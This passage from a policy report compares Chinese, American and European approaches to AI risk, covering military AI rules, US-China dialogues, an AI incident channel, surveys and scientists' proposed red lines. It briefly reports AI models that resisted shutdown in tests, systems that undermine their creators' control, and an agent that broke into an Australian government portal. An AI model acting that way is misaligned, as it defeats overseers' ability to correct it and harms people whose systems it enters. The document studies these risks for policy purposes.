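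Still, China's emphasis on being able to stop a weapon is sensible. A person can stop a machine without knowing why it went wrong, and commanders can demand a working stop button now, whereas nobody knows how to make a large neural network fully understandable.

### The American rule

In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, so nobody has to approve each shot.

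The directive would allow the imaginary drone if it passed realistic tests and, in most cases, a review by senior officials. If the drone couldn't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it would have to stop or request instructions. The directive requires more human understanding than China's five characteristics do. Operators must have training and a readily understandable interface, and the people responsible must have an appropriate understanding of the technology. But a clear display can show what the drone has decided without showing why, and the directive doesn't require an explanation of each choice of target.

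A weapon that can't be recalled after launch could meet the American rule if its commander had set tight limits in advance. Under China's paper, it would fall outside the "acceptable" category because people couldn't suspend it, but it wouldn't be "unacceptable" unless it also had the other characteristics of that category. The American directive binds the US military, while China's working paper is a negotiating proposal that places no duties on the PLA.

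### Two promises by presidents

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments reported the point about nuclear weapons.

The statement covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. A president who has a few minutes to respond to an AI's warning of an attack keeps formal control, even if he cannot check the warning. This gap matters in China as elsewhere. Yuan (2026) reviews Chinese interest in military AI, including for nuclear command and control.

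Donald Trump and Xi made a broader promise when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, six months after agreeing to open [a government dialogue on AI]. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

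Bessent's wording varied. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include choosing a supply route, then of "major military actions", and later of launching a "major military operation". Under the narrowest version, a general could approve the start of a campaign and leave every later strike to machines.

The promise is also weaker than the one made in Lima in 2024, because the presidents spoke then of human control, whereas Bessent spoke of people being involved. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in ten minutes is involved, but has just over a second to consider each one.

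The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried includes no Chinese account of the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. China's language earlier in the year was stronger than Bessent's. In March, according to a bilingual transcript of his remarks, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran and objected to algorithms holding the power of life and death. The headline called for military AI to be 由人主导, "led by people", which implies more than being involved. The official English version translates this as "human primacy" and 失控 (loss of control) as "technological runaway".

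Jiang was attacking American conduct, so his words don't establish what Xi accepted in Shenzhen. If China publishes its own version, the verb it uses will help clarify this.

### The Geneva decision

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the members of the CCW agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes an overwhelming majority in favour of going further and negotiating a binding treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish one within a year. After an all-night session, Russian objections defeated the plan.

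The members instead agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that talks will continue until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames the weak result on opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

Any of the CCW's 128 members, including China, could have blocked the decision, so China at least accepted the weaker mandate. That fits its earlier caution. In 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. In 2024 China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted for further talks on the subject.

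How the drafters define the weapons they want to restrict will affect China more than the general promise of rules. If the definition covered only weapons with all five of China's characteristics, China could sign a binding ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want. A rule that required operators to understand how a weapon selects its targets would be much harder for both China and the United States to accept.

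### Are such promises worth anything?

Sceptics dismiss such statements as "cheap talk", an objection CSET acknowledged in an earlier study of 58 Chinese journal articles from 2016–2020. China can tell the UN that people control its weapons while the PLA automates them, and the United States can do the same. A drone looks the same from outside whether or not its software waits for human approval, and methods of checking such claims are still immature.

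The sceptics have some historical support. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons created a norm but had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which badly wanted the weapons, secretly expanded its programme after joining.

Supporters reply that a shared norm can still be useful. An officer or engineer who objects to removing people from a decision can quote their own president. After an accident, the other side can ask who approved the strike, and a government that has promised human involvement will find it awkward to admit that no one did. Diplomats also need an agreed principle before they can argue about details.

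The Lima statement is believable because neither Xi nor an American president has much reason to let a machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons. For the same reason, it probably changed little. Each side would have more incentive to break a similar promise about conventional weapons, because waiting for a person to decide takes time. Rong and Hu made a similar point about deterrence, writing that intelligent weapons would frighten an enemy far less if AI had no authority to fire them.

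The Shenzhen promise therefore requires more restraint, and governments have more reason to doubt each other's compliance. Even without inspectors, governments could make the promise more useful by stating publicly whether a person must approve each target, each list of targets, or only the start of an operation, and what information that person must see first.

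## How far do Chinese and Western framings differ when compared side by side?

The West has no single framing of AI risk to compare with China's. The heads of leading American laboratories have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but the American government has dismissed such fears. The EU has addressed some of them in law, and Britain has set up an institute to test how well founded they are. Chinese official texts have something in common with each of these positions.

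### Four Western framings

The best-known warning from American laboratories is a one-sentence statement that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in May 2023. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). In this framing, the model itself may be the danger, because training could give it goals that nobody chose. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic researchers were still warning of extinction in September 2026, the month Amodei called for a slowdown.

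The Trump administration worries more about falling behind. Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". In September 2026 The Straits Times carried the headline "Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China".

American policy is less dismissive in its details. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a given output, and called this an obstacle to using AI in defence. It told officials to test leading models for national security risks, and to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Both governments therefore treat a chatbot's politics as a risk, but the American order covers what agencies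 buy, while the CAC decides which chatbots the public can use.

Some American states take catastrophic AI risk more seriously than the federal government does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including models that evade their developer's control. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Zhang and colleagues note that New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

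The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and gives extra duties to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A Code of Practice from July 2025, which providers can follow to show compliance, names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers that follow the code define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that current models haven't reached, and estimate when a model will reach it. They also have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

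Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and publishes much of what it finds, but has no power to make rules. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes its work as covering both possible future threats, such as deception and loss of control, and harms that people can already observe. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and put more stress on crime and hostile states. A Chinese translator could use 安全 (*anquan*) for both "Safety" and "Security".

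### A comparison of 44 documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars. They collected the texts in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy each discussed, then rated the agreement between the two countries. "Strong" meant most or all passages agreed, "moderate" meant they overlapped but differed in important ways, and "weak" meant they mostly differed.

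The two countries agreed strongly or moderately on seven of the eight kinds of risk, and only weakly on privacy. Agreement was strong on unreliable systems and on users who aren't told how a system reaches its decisions, and moderate on explainability, dangerous capabilities, bias, cybersecurity and robustness (how well a system works in unusual conditions). The two countries agreed less about remedies. Both favoured using AI to improve safety and consulting a wide range of groups, but they had little in common on liability, disclosure or restrictions on data and computing power.

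Some "moderate" ratings cover large differences. American documents expressed more optimism about rules and methods for explainability, while Chinese ones tended to present opacity as a problem inherent in the technology, as TC260 still does. American companies had promised independent testing, while an Alibaba white paper suggested a neutral third party for companies that couldn't do the testing themselves.

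The gap was wider on chemical weapons. CAICT grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as illegal content. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already learn from the internet. A model could pass a content test for forbidden recipes and still help a weapon-maker with many steps that look harmless.

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that American laboratories worried about AI that is too persuasive, while Chinese documents rarely mentioned it. But they note that Chinese rules have long singled out algorithms that can mobilise the public. Chen Yixin's 2026 warning about mass-produced political rumours suggests that Chinese officials fear much the same ability, mainly when their opponents use it.

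Much of the American half of the study is outdated. Of its 189 passages, 161 come from executive branch documents, many of them from Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The agreement on reliability and transparency rests mainly on a risk framework from the standards institute NIST, which outlasted the order, but the agreement on weapons depended much more on the order itself. Companies wrote nearly half of the Chinese passages but only 12% of the American ones, so the study partly compares Chinese firms with American officials.

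### Expert statements from 2024

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by experts and officials in the US and China. For the Chinese half, they searched for terms such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They found shared worries about AI that rapidly improves itself, copies itself or escapes human control. In one of the Chinese statements, from 2020, Fang Binxing, best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, wrote that AI might harm people to defend its "right to survive".

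Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or security threats, and said they weren't trying to describe the debate about how likely such risks are. Their list is good evidence that prominent people in both countries had these fears by 2024, but it can't show how common the fears were. They described the Chinese scholars who worried about existential risk as an influential minority.

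Part of the list is out of date. It quotes TC260's 2024 clause on long-term risks, which the committee later left out of the filing standard's list. Several of the American quotations come from senators who wanted Congress to study or regulate extreme risks, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

### Is Chinese policy free of existential risk?

Oldenburg and Papyshev reached a very different conclusion about China. Most of their paper is a close reading of three American manifestos. In one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development. In another, the investor Marc Andreessen wants faster progress and fewer rules. The third, by the Distributed AI Research Institute, focuses on harm to marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the future as more or less fixed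 unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. They then look for the same way of thinking in national policies.

They devote one paragraph to China. They write that Chinese policy is closely tied to national development plans and does not adopt "liberal-democratic frames of speculative existential risk". In their account, it relies on central planning and presents AI as indispensable for social stability and economic modernisation. They cite a 2024 study for this and don't analyse any Chinese documents themselves.

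Good evidence supports the first part of the claim. Version 3.0 of TC260's Framework still makes innovation and development the "first priority", and ministries and standards bodies write the rules with little public debate.

The second part was already too strong in 2024, when TC260 first warned about AI escaping human control. The national emergency plan and later versions of the Framework made it very hard to defend. In a 2025 white paper on national security, the State Council also promised a "rapid, effective response" to risks from technologies such as AI.

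Chinese speeches and guidance mention existential risk, but the binding rules barely mention it, and the guidance usually presents it as something to manage while development continues. The label "speculative" is also less useful now that TC260 cites tests in which models resisted shutdown.

### What the public thinks

In surveys, Chinese and Western respondents differ less on extinction than the contrast between worried Westerners and confident Chinese would suggest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, conducted in early 2026. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including, in the English version, "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity" and "As AI increasingly takes over decision-making, we risk losing control over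 our lives".

| Country | Existential threat | Losing control over our lives |
|---|---|---|
| France | 5.65 | 5.31 |
| United Kingdom | 5.60 | 5.34 |
| United States | 5.59 | 5.27 |
| Finland | 5.54 | 4.74 |
| Spain | 5.40 | 5.19 |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | 5.11 |
| Germany | 5.03 | 5.05 |
| China | 4.89 | 4.20 |
| Italy | 4.85 | 5.12 |

On average, Chinese respondents leaned towards agreeing that unchecked AI could threaten humanity. Italians agreed slightly less, and the gap between France and Italy was larger than the gap between the United States and China. China differed much more from the other countries on the second statement, where its average was close to neutral.

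Translation may account for some of these gaps. Jungherr and colleagues wrote the questions in German, and Ipsos translated them into English and then from English into the other languages. The German statement says that uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat, whereas the English and Chinese versions say only that it *could* be. The weaker claim is easier to agree with, which may be why Germans appear less worried than the British. Chinese respondents were also asked whether AI would help political parties manipulate 选民 ("voters"), a question that fits poorly in a one-party state.

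Chinese students looked much less worried in an earlier survey. Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024 for *Survey* (2024), which closely followed American polls. Only 17% thought AI could threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed. In a YouGov poll, 44% of American adults had said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. About 35% of the students supported a six-month pause on large AI systems, compared with 58–61% of Americans.

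The comparison exaggerates the national difference because it sets elite students against a whole population. In another poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the laboratory leaders' statement on extinction in 2023, but when a student association put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates a year later, only about 40% agreed. The questions also differed, since the Chinese one asked how worried people were about a threat and the American one asked how likely extinction was. When Corvino and Li asked which AI risks concerned the students most, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

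The students were much clearer about wanting regulation, with 85% in favour. Zeng Yi's research centre found a similar pattern in a separate Chinese survey: 91% wanted mandatory safety rules for large models used in public services, but only about a third supported any kind of pause. These answers match government policy, perhaps because official messages persuade people, because respondents are being careful about what they say, or because they simply agree with the policy.

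Chinese respondents are also more positive about AI's benefits. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites figures showing that more than 85% of them expect AI products to do more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that the gap with Germany and France narrowed slightly between 2022 and 2025, as the share expecting more good than harm rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 9 in China.

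Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI, but 79% said they used AI tools even though they didn't always trust them, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific economies surveyed. A person can honestly give both answers, so enthusiasm doesn't imply trust, and neither answer is a good measure of how safe people think AI is.

### Five points of comparison

The table below leaves out the British institute, which mostly tests models rather than promoting a policy. The column on laboratories relies heavily on Anthropic, which has published more of its views than most of its rivals.

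| | China | US administration | US laboratories | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Faulty technology, hostile users, foreign control of supplies | Losing the lead to China | Models with unintended goals, and misuse | Severe harm from the most capable models |
| Meaning of opacity | Errors nobody can trace; closed models outsiders can't check | An obstacle to military use | Deception that tests may miss | Too little information for users and regulators |
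| Responsible party | Companies, under state supervision | Companies, with few federal duties | Developers, with outside evaluators | Providers, under the Commission's supervision |
| Preferred remedy | Filing, testing, monitoring and emergency response | Faster building and export controls | Capability thresholds, interpretability and outside tests | Legal duties to assess, document and report |
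| Slowing down | Rejects American calls to do so | Opposed | Divided; Amodei wants a coordinated slowdown | No general limit, but can restrict a model |

China resembles the EU most in whom it holds responsible and how it supervises them. Both expect companies to assess their models and give regulators the results. But the EU's duties on catastrophic risk are binding, and the EU has no equivalent of China's tests for loyalty to the political system.

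Beijing's position on slowing AI development is closest to the Trump administration's, since each fears that caution would help the other. But TC260's account of what an uncontrolled model might do is close to that of the American laboratories, because it draws on industry test reports.

### Culture or political interest?

Writers who explain the differences by culture usually begin with philosophy. In an essay for Asia Times, Jan Krikke traces Western alarm to a "Promethean guilt" about unlimited invention that runs from *Frankenstein* to the Manhattan Project. He argues that Chinese thought draws on Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions that see intelligence as part of nature rather than a rival to humanity, and that Chinese planners therefore trust society to steer technology.

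Taiwan is a useful test of this idea because it shares those traditions but has a different political system. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Taiwanese respondents were much closer to Americans than to mainland Chinese in their concern about losing control over their lives, so shared culture poorly explains why mainland respondents worried less. Taiwanese respondents were closer to the mainland on AI's benefits, averaging 5.00 on a four-question index, compared with 5.24 in China and 4.55 in the United States. Shared culture might explain some of this optimism, but so might Taiwan's large chip industry.

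Ancient philosophy also can't explain rapid change. TC260's warnings about uncontrolled AI grew much more concrete between 2024 and 2026, while Confucianism stayed the same. A shared Western tradition can't explain why Vance and Amodei disagree so sharply, either.

Recent history is a more convincing explanation of public opinion. Asterisk reports that more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, while people elsewhere in the country were getting rich. Officials presented the change as inevitable. Many people concluded that anyone who missed the latest opportunity would be left behind for good, a fear the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls a "last bus" mentality. That fear is consistent with the rush to install OpenClaw despite official warnings. If this explanation is right, attitudes should differ between the northeast, where the layoffs were concentrated,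 and the booming southern coast, but none of these surveys reports results by region.

Political interest explains more about the official positions. An AI that nobody can direct would threaten the Communist Party's rule as well as public safety. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a slowdown that might keep it behind, while a company in the lead loses less by proposing one. Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, a September 2026 reading of Chen Yixin's essay, argues that both governments have their own reasons to want stronger controls.

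This explanation is too easy to apply, because almost any statement serves some interest. A warning about AI can be read as a way to hold back rivals, and silence as a way to protect one's own industry. Statements that don't clearly serve the speaker's interests are therefore more informative. TC260 warned about open models even though they are China's great commercial success, and Huang Tiejun published his "superbrain" article in 2015, long before the subject was politically useful. Interests probably have more influence on which remedies officials choose and whom they blame than on whether Chinese experts believe in the danger.

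### What the evidence leaves out

Censorship affects both texts and surveys. Corvino and Li promised anonymity, but the students had to supply their WeChat IDs to be paid. In an online discussion of *Survey*, one of its authors recalled that the students he dealt with seemed relaxed and mostly amused. This is mildly reassuring about their answers on technology, but less so about their answers on the government. The problem is worse for published texts. A Chinese researcher can warn that companies might hide a dangerous accident, but would find it much harder to publish an article arguing that Party officials might do so. A foreign reader therefore can't infer from the absence of such articles how many researchers hold that view.

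Foreigners also see only a selection of what Chinese authors do publish. Wasil and Durgin used existing English translations where they could find them, so earlier translators influenced which statements were easiest to include. A group that works on AI safety tends to translate scientists' warnings, while a defence think tank looks for plans to use AI in war. Even accurate translations can therefore give readers a distorted idea of what most Chinese experts discuss.

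Many of the intermediaries want the two countries to cooperate. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and his team took some of its Chinese government documents from a report by Concordia AI. The team set out to find common ground and discussed in detail only the subjects with strong or moderate agreement. None of this makes the findings wrong, and the team disclosed its method. But it only lists the subjects it rated weak, such as liability and disclosure, and a reader would learn more about where talks might fail from an analysis of those.

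## What have China and other governments agreed on AI safety?

China has signed international statements warning that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In September 2026, it agreed with the United States to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of the published texts requires a laboratory in either country to test a model, report an accident or stop its work.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

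Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, more than two dozen other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. The signatories promised to identify shared risks and develop their own policies to address them, but set no deadlines. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to cooperate on testing models before release. China wasn't part of that group, but Britain had reserved some sessions for like-minded countries, so China's absence is only weak evidence that it was unwilling to cooperate on testing.

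China and the United States backed each other's non-binding resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused.

Talks between China and the United States on AI began in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chinese state television's *中美AI“拐点”？* (2026) lists technological risks and global governance among the subjects. The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office. The only concrete result of that period was the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

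AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, but gave no date or agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found that both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" in their accounts of the summit but meant different things by it.

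### Two accounts of one agreement

The trade negotiators discussed AI next. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi arrived in Washington. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mostly covers the trade talks and mentions AI only in its last sentence.

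The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and Beijing published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
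| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |

The passages are so similar that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. The most visible difference is the name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Beijing's text doesn't use the term. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. Washington almost certainly intends its channel to cover existing AI too, because Trump signed an order days later telling the American government to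 use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

The difference in prepositions matters slightly more, because a session in October would have fit Washington's wording but not Beijing's. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, presumably the New York talks.

Neither text describes the incident channel as finished. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that he understood it was already running. But in November, Bessent still referred to an agreement to establish it.

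Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official English text, lists AI seventh of eight items. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), found no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stability between the two countries depend less on the presidents' personal relationship. Regular meetings of officials would serve that purpose even if the first few were uneventful.

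### An alarm line with no rules for using it

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear what the two sides would tell each other, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. No Chinese agency has openly taken responsibility for the channel, according to Wang Zhiyuan's commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) on the technology site Huxiu. Wang also describes a dispute over who decides that a threat to national security is serious, because a country that set the threshold alone could decide what the other hears about.

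Two cases from 2026 illustrate the difficulty. In September CNN reported that a chatbot used by American military analysts had wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst caught the mistake. No AI had escaped anyone's control, and nobody was hurt. A channel meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries ought to cover such a case, but Washington would then have to admit that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake. (Wang suggests that the CNN report prompted the channel, because the New York talks began two days later. It may have added urgency, but the presidents had agreed to talk about AI in May.)

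The other case began in June, when an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data broke into a government portal. According to Chinese state television, OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. The speed of an alarm line between governments depends on how quickly companies report to them. If the portal had been Chinese, the American government could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI had discovered the break-in and told Washington.

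Commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was a telegraph link. The 1963 agreement that set it up specified the terminals, the cable route and a backup radio circuit. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of one of its nuclear weapons. A similar clause for AI could start with a short list of incidents, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's computers or an agent attacking another country's systems without orders.

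Even a well-designed hotline doesn't help if one side won't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the American defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.

### Did the November talks take place?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command.

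Sharing testing practices discloses much less than sharing test results. An American tester could explain how to keep a model from recognising a test without revealing what any particular model did. Some methods would be too dangerous to share, because a test that brings out a model's full hacking ability also shows how to use that ability. The CAC's compulsory tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, while the US government leaves most testing before release to companies, so American officials would have practices to describe but few federal requirements.

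Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI *anquan* risks and keep AI under human control. Trump proposes more cooperation on farm goods, energy and 超级智能 ("super intelligence"), so Xinhua kept each leader's own term. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) confirms that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

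It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue met. Xinhua's account doesn't mention a session, and neither does the Reuters report of Bessent's television interview the next day, in which he announced the understanding on military decisions. The governments may have held a session without publicising it, or counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. By contrast, Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, which the presidents set up in the same year, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

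### The route through the UN and Shanghai

China has put more public effort into multilateral agreements. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is more specific. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) counts 13 proposals in it, including shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests, a global framework for sharing information about threats, more spending on interpretability, and safety guidelines for open-source communities.

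Some of these would be valuable if anyone carried them out. Concordia notes that the plan was issued in the conference's name rather than the central government's and doesn't identify an agency to implement it. Mutual recognition would also be hard to arrange while China's main safety test includes political loyalty. The UN General Assembly met one of the plan's requests in August 2025 by setting up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI.

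At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (世界人工智能合作组织), with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Its three announced goals are to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinate governance. A country such as Laos or Kenya could get cheaper models and training for its engineers through the first two. None of the goals requires members to test models or report accidents.

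A year later the Shanghai conference produced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Few of these countries train models near the frontier, so safety rules agreed among the partners would have little effect on the most dangerous systems unless China applied the rules to its own laboratories. The United States is unlikely to join. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI.

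### What the scientists ask for

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on much stricter measures than their governments have. They met four times between October 2023 and July 2025 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued a joint statement each time.

At the first meeting, in England, they asked governments to require registration of models above certain capability levels. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or persistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do these things. In Venice that September, they asked for emergency preparedness agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers, and independent research on verification.

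The Shanghai statement of July 2025 repeated the call for red lines and asked for research on systems that are safe by design. Earlier statements had mostly treated the danger as a future one, but this one warned that some systems were already able to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and sometimes tended to do so. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun.

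The statements are not binding, and people who attend such meetings are more worried than most of their colleagues. But the Beijing list would be a reasonable first draft of what the incident channel should cover, because Chinese scientists have already accepted it and most of its items describe behaviour an investigator could look for. "Seeking power" is the exception, since officials could argue for years about what it means.

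Some scientists worried about AI risk also have access to Chinese leaders. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that AI that controls its own training could go beyond what humans can predict and control. Hinton met Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a Politburo member, on the visit when he signed the Shanghai statement. The official accounts don't reveal which risks they discussed.

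### Willing to coordinate, or looking for better terms?

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page July memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects Chinese statements as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate on AI. MIRI has a reason to look for such evidence, because the halt it advocates would need China's cooperation. The memo quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. It also quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that everybody ignores.

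The memo shows that senior officials have said such things repeatedly, in public and over several years. It is weaker evidence of what China would accept. Seven of its 12 entries concern officials or government documents, and the other five concern academics and China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Zeng Yi appears in four of those five. MIRI quotes Xi's July 2026 warning about loss of control but omits his complaint in the same speech about countries that stretch the idea of national security. None of the quoted officials offers to slow Chinese development, and two months later Beijing rejected American calls to do so.

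Sceptics think China wants recognition as an equal and fewer limits on its access to chips, and Chinese sources partly support this view. When the foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May, it described China and the United States as the two leading AI powers. An analysis published by Fudan University expected the talks to lean towards trade and export controls because trade negotiators had taken over from diplomats. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", according to the foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). A week later, a commentary from China Economic Net used the new dialogue to argue against barriers to technology and trade.

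But some of the facts fit the sceptical reading poorly. Wang reports that China agreed to the dialogue even though Greer had kept chip controls off the agenda for the New York talks. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department tightened the limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Xi still called for more coordination on AI. Asia Times also found suspicion on the Chinese side, among commentators who thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race.

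The two readings can both be true. A government can fear uncontrolled AI and also want more chips, much as the American government can want both an incident channel and a bigger lead. Caixin columnist Chen Changhua (2026) argues that neither country will slow down without an agreement on how to regulate AI, however worried each becomes. If he is right, China's refusal to slow down unilaterally doesn't show whether its concern is real.

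More speeches won't settle whether a government is sincere either. To use invented figures, if a sincere government had a 95% chance of giving a speech on human control and an opportunistic one had a 90% chance, hearing the speech should raise the odds of sincerity by only about 6%. If their chances of voluntarily reporting a dangerous accident at one of their own laboratories were 30% and 3%, one such report would multiply the odds by ten. Other conduct that requires a sacrifice from a government and earns it little praise would also be better evidence than a speech.

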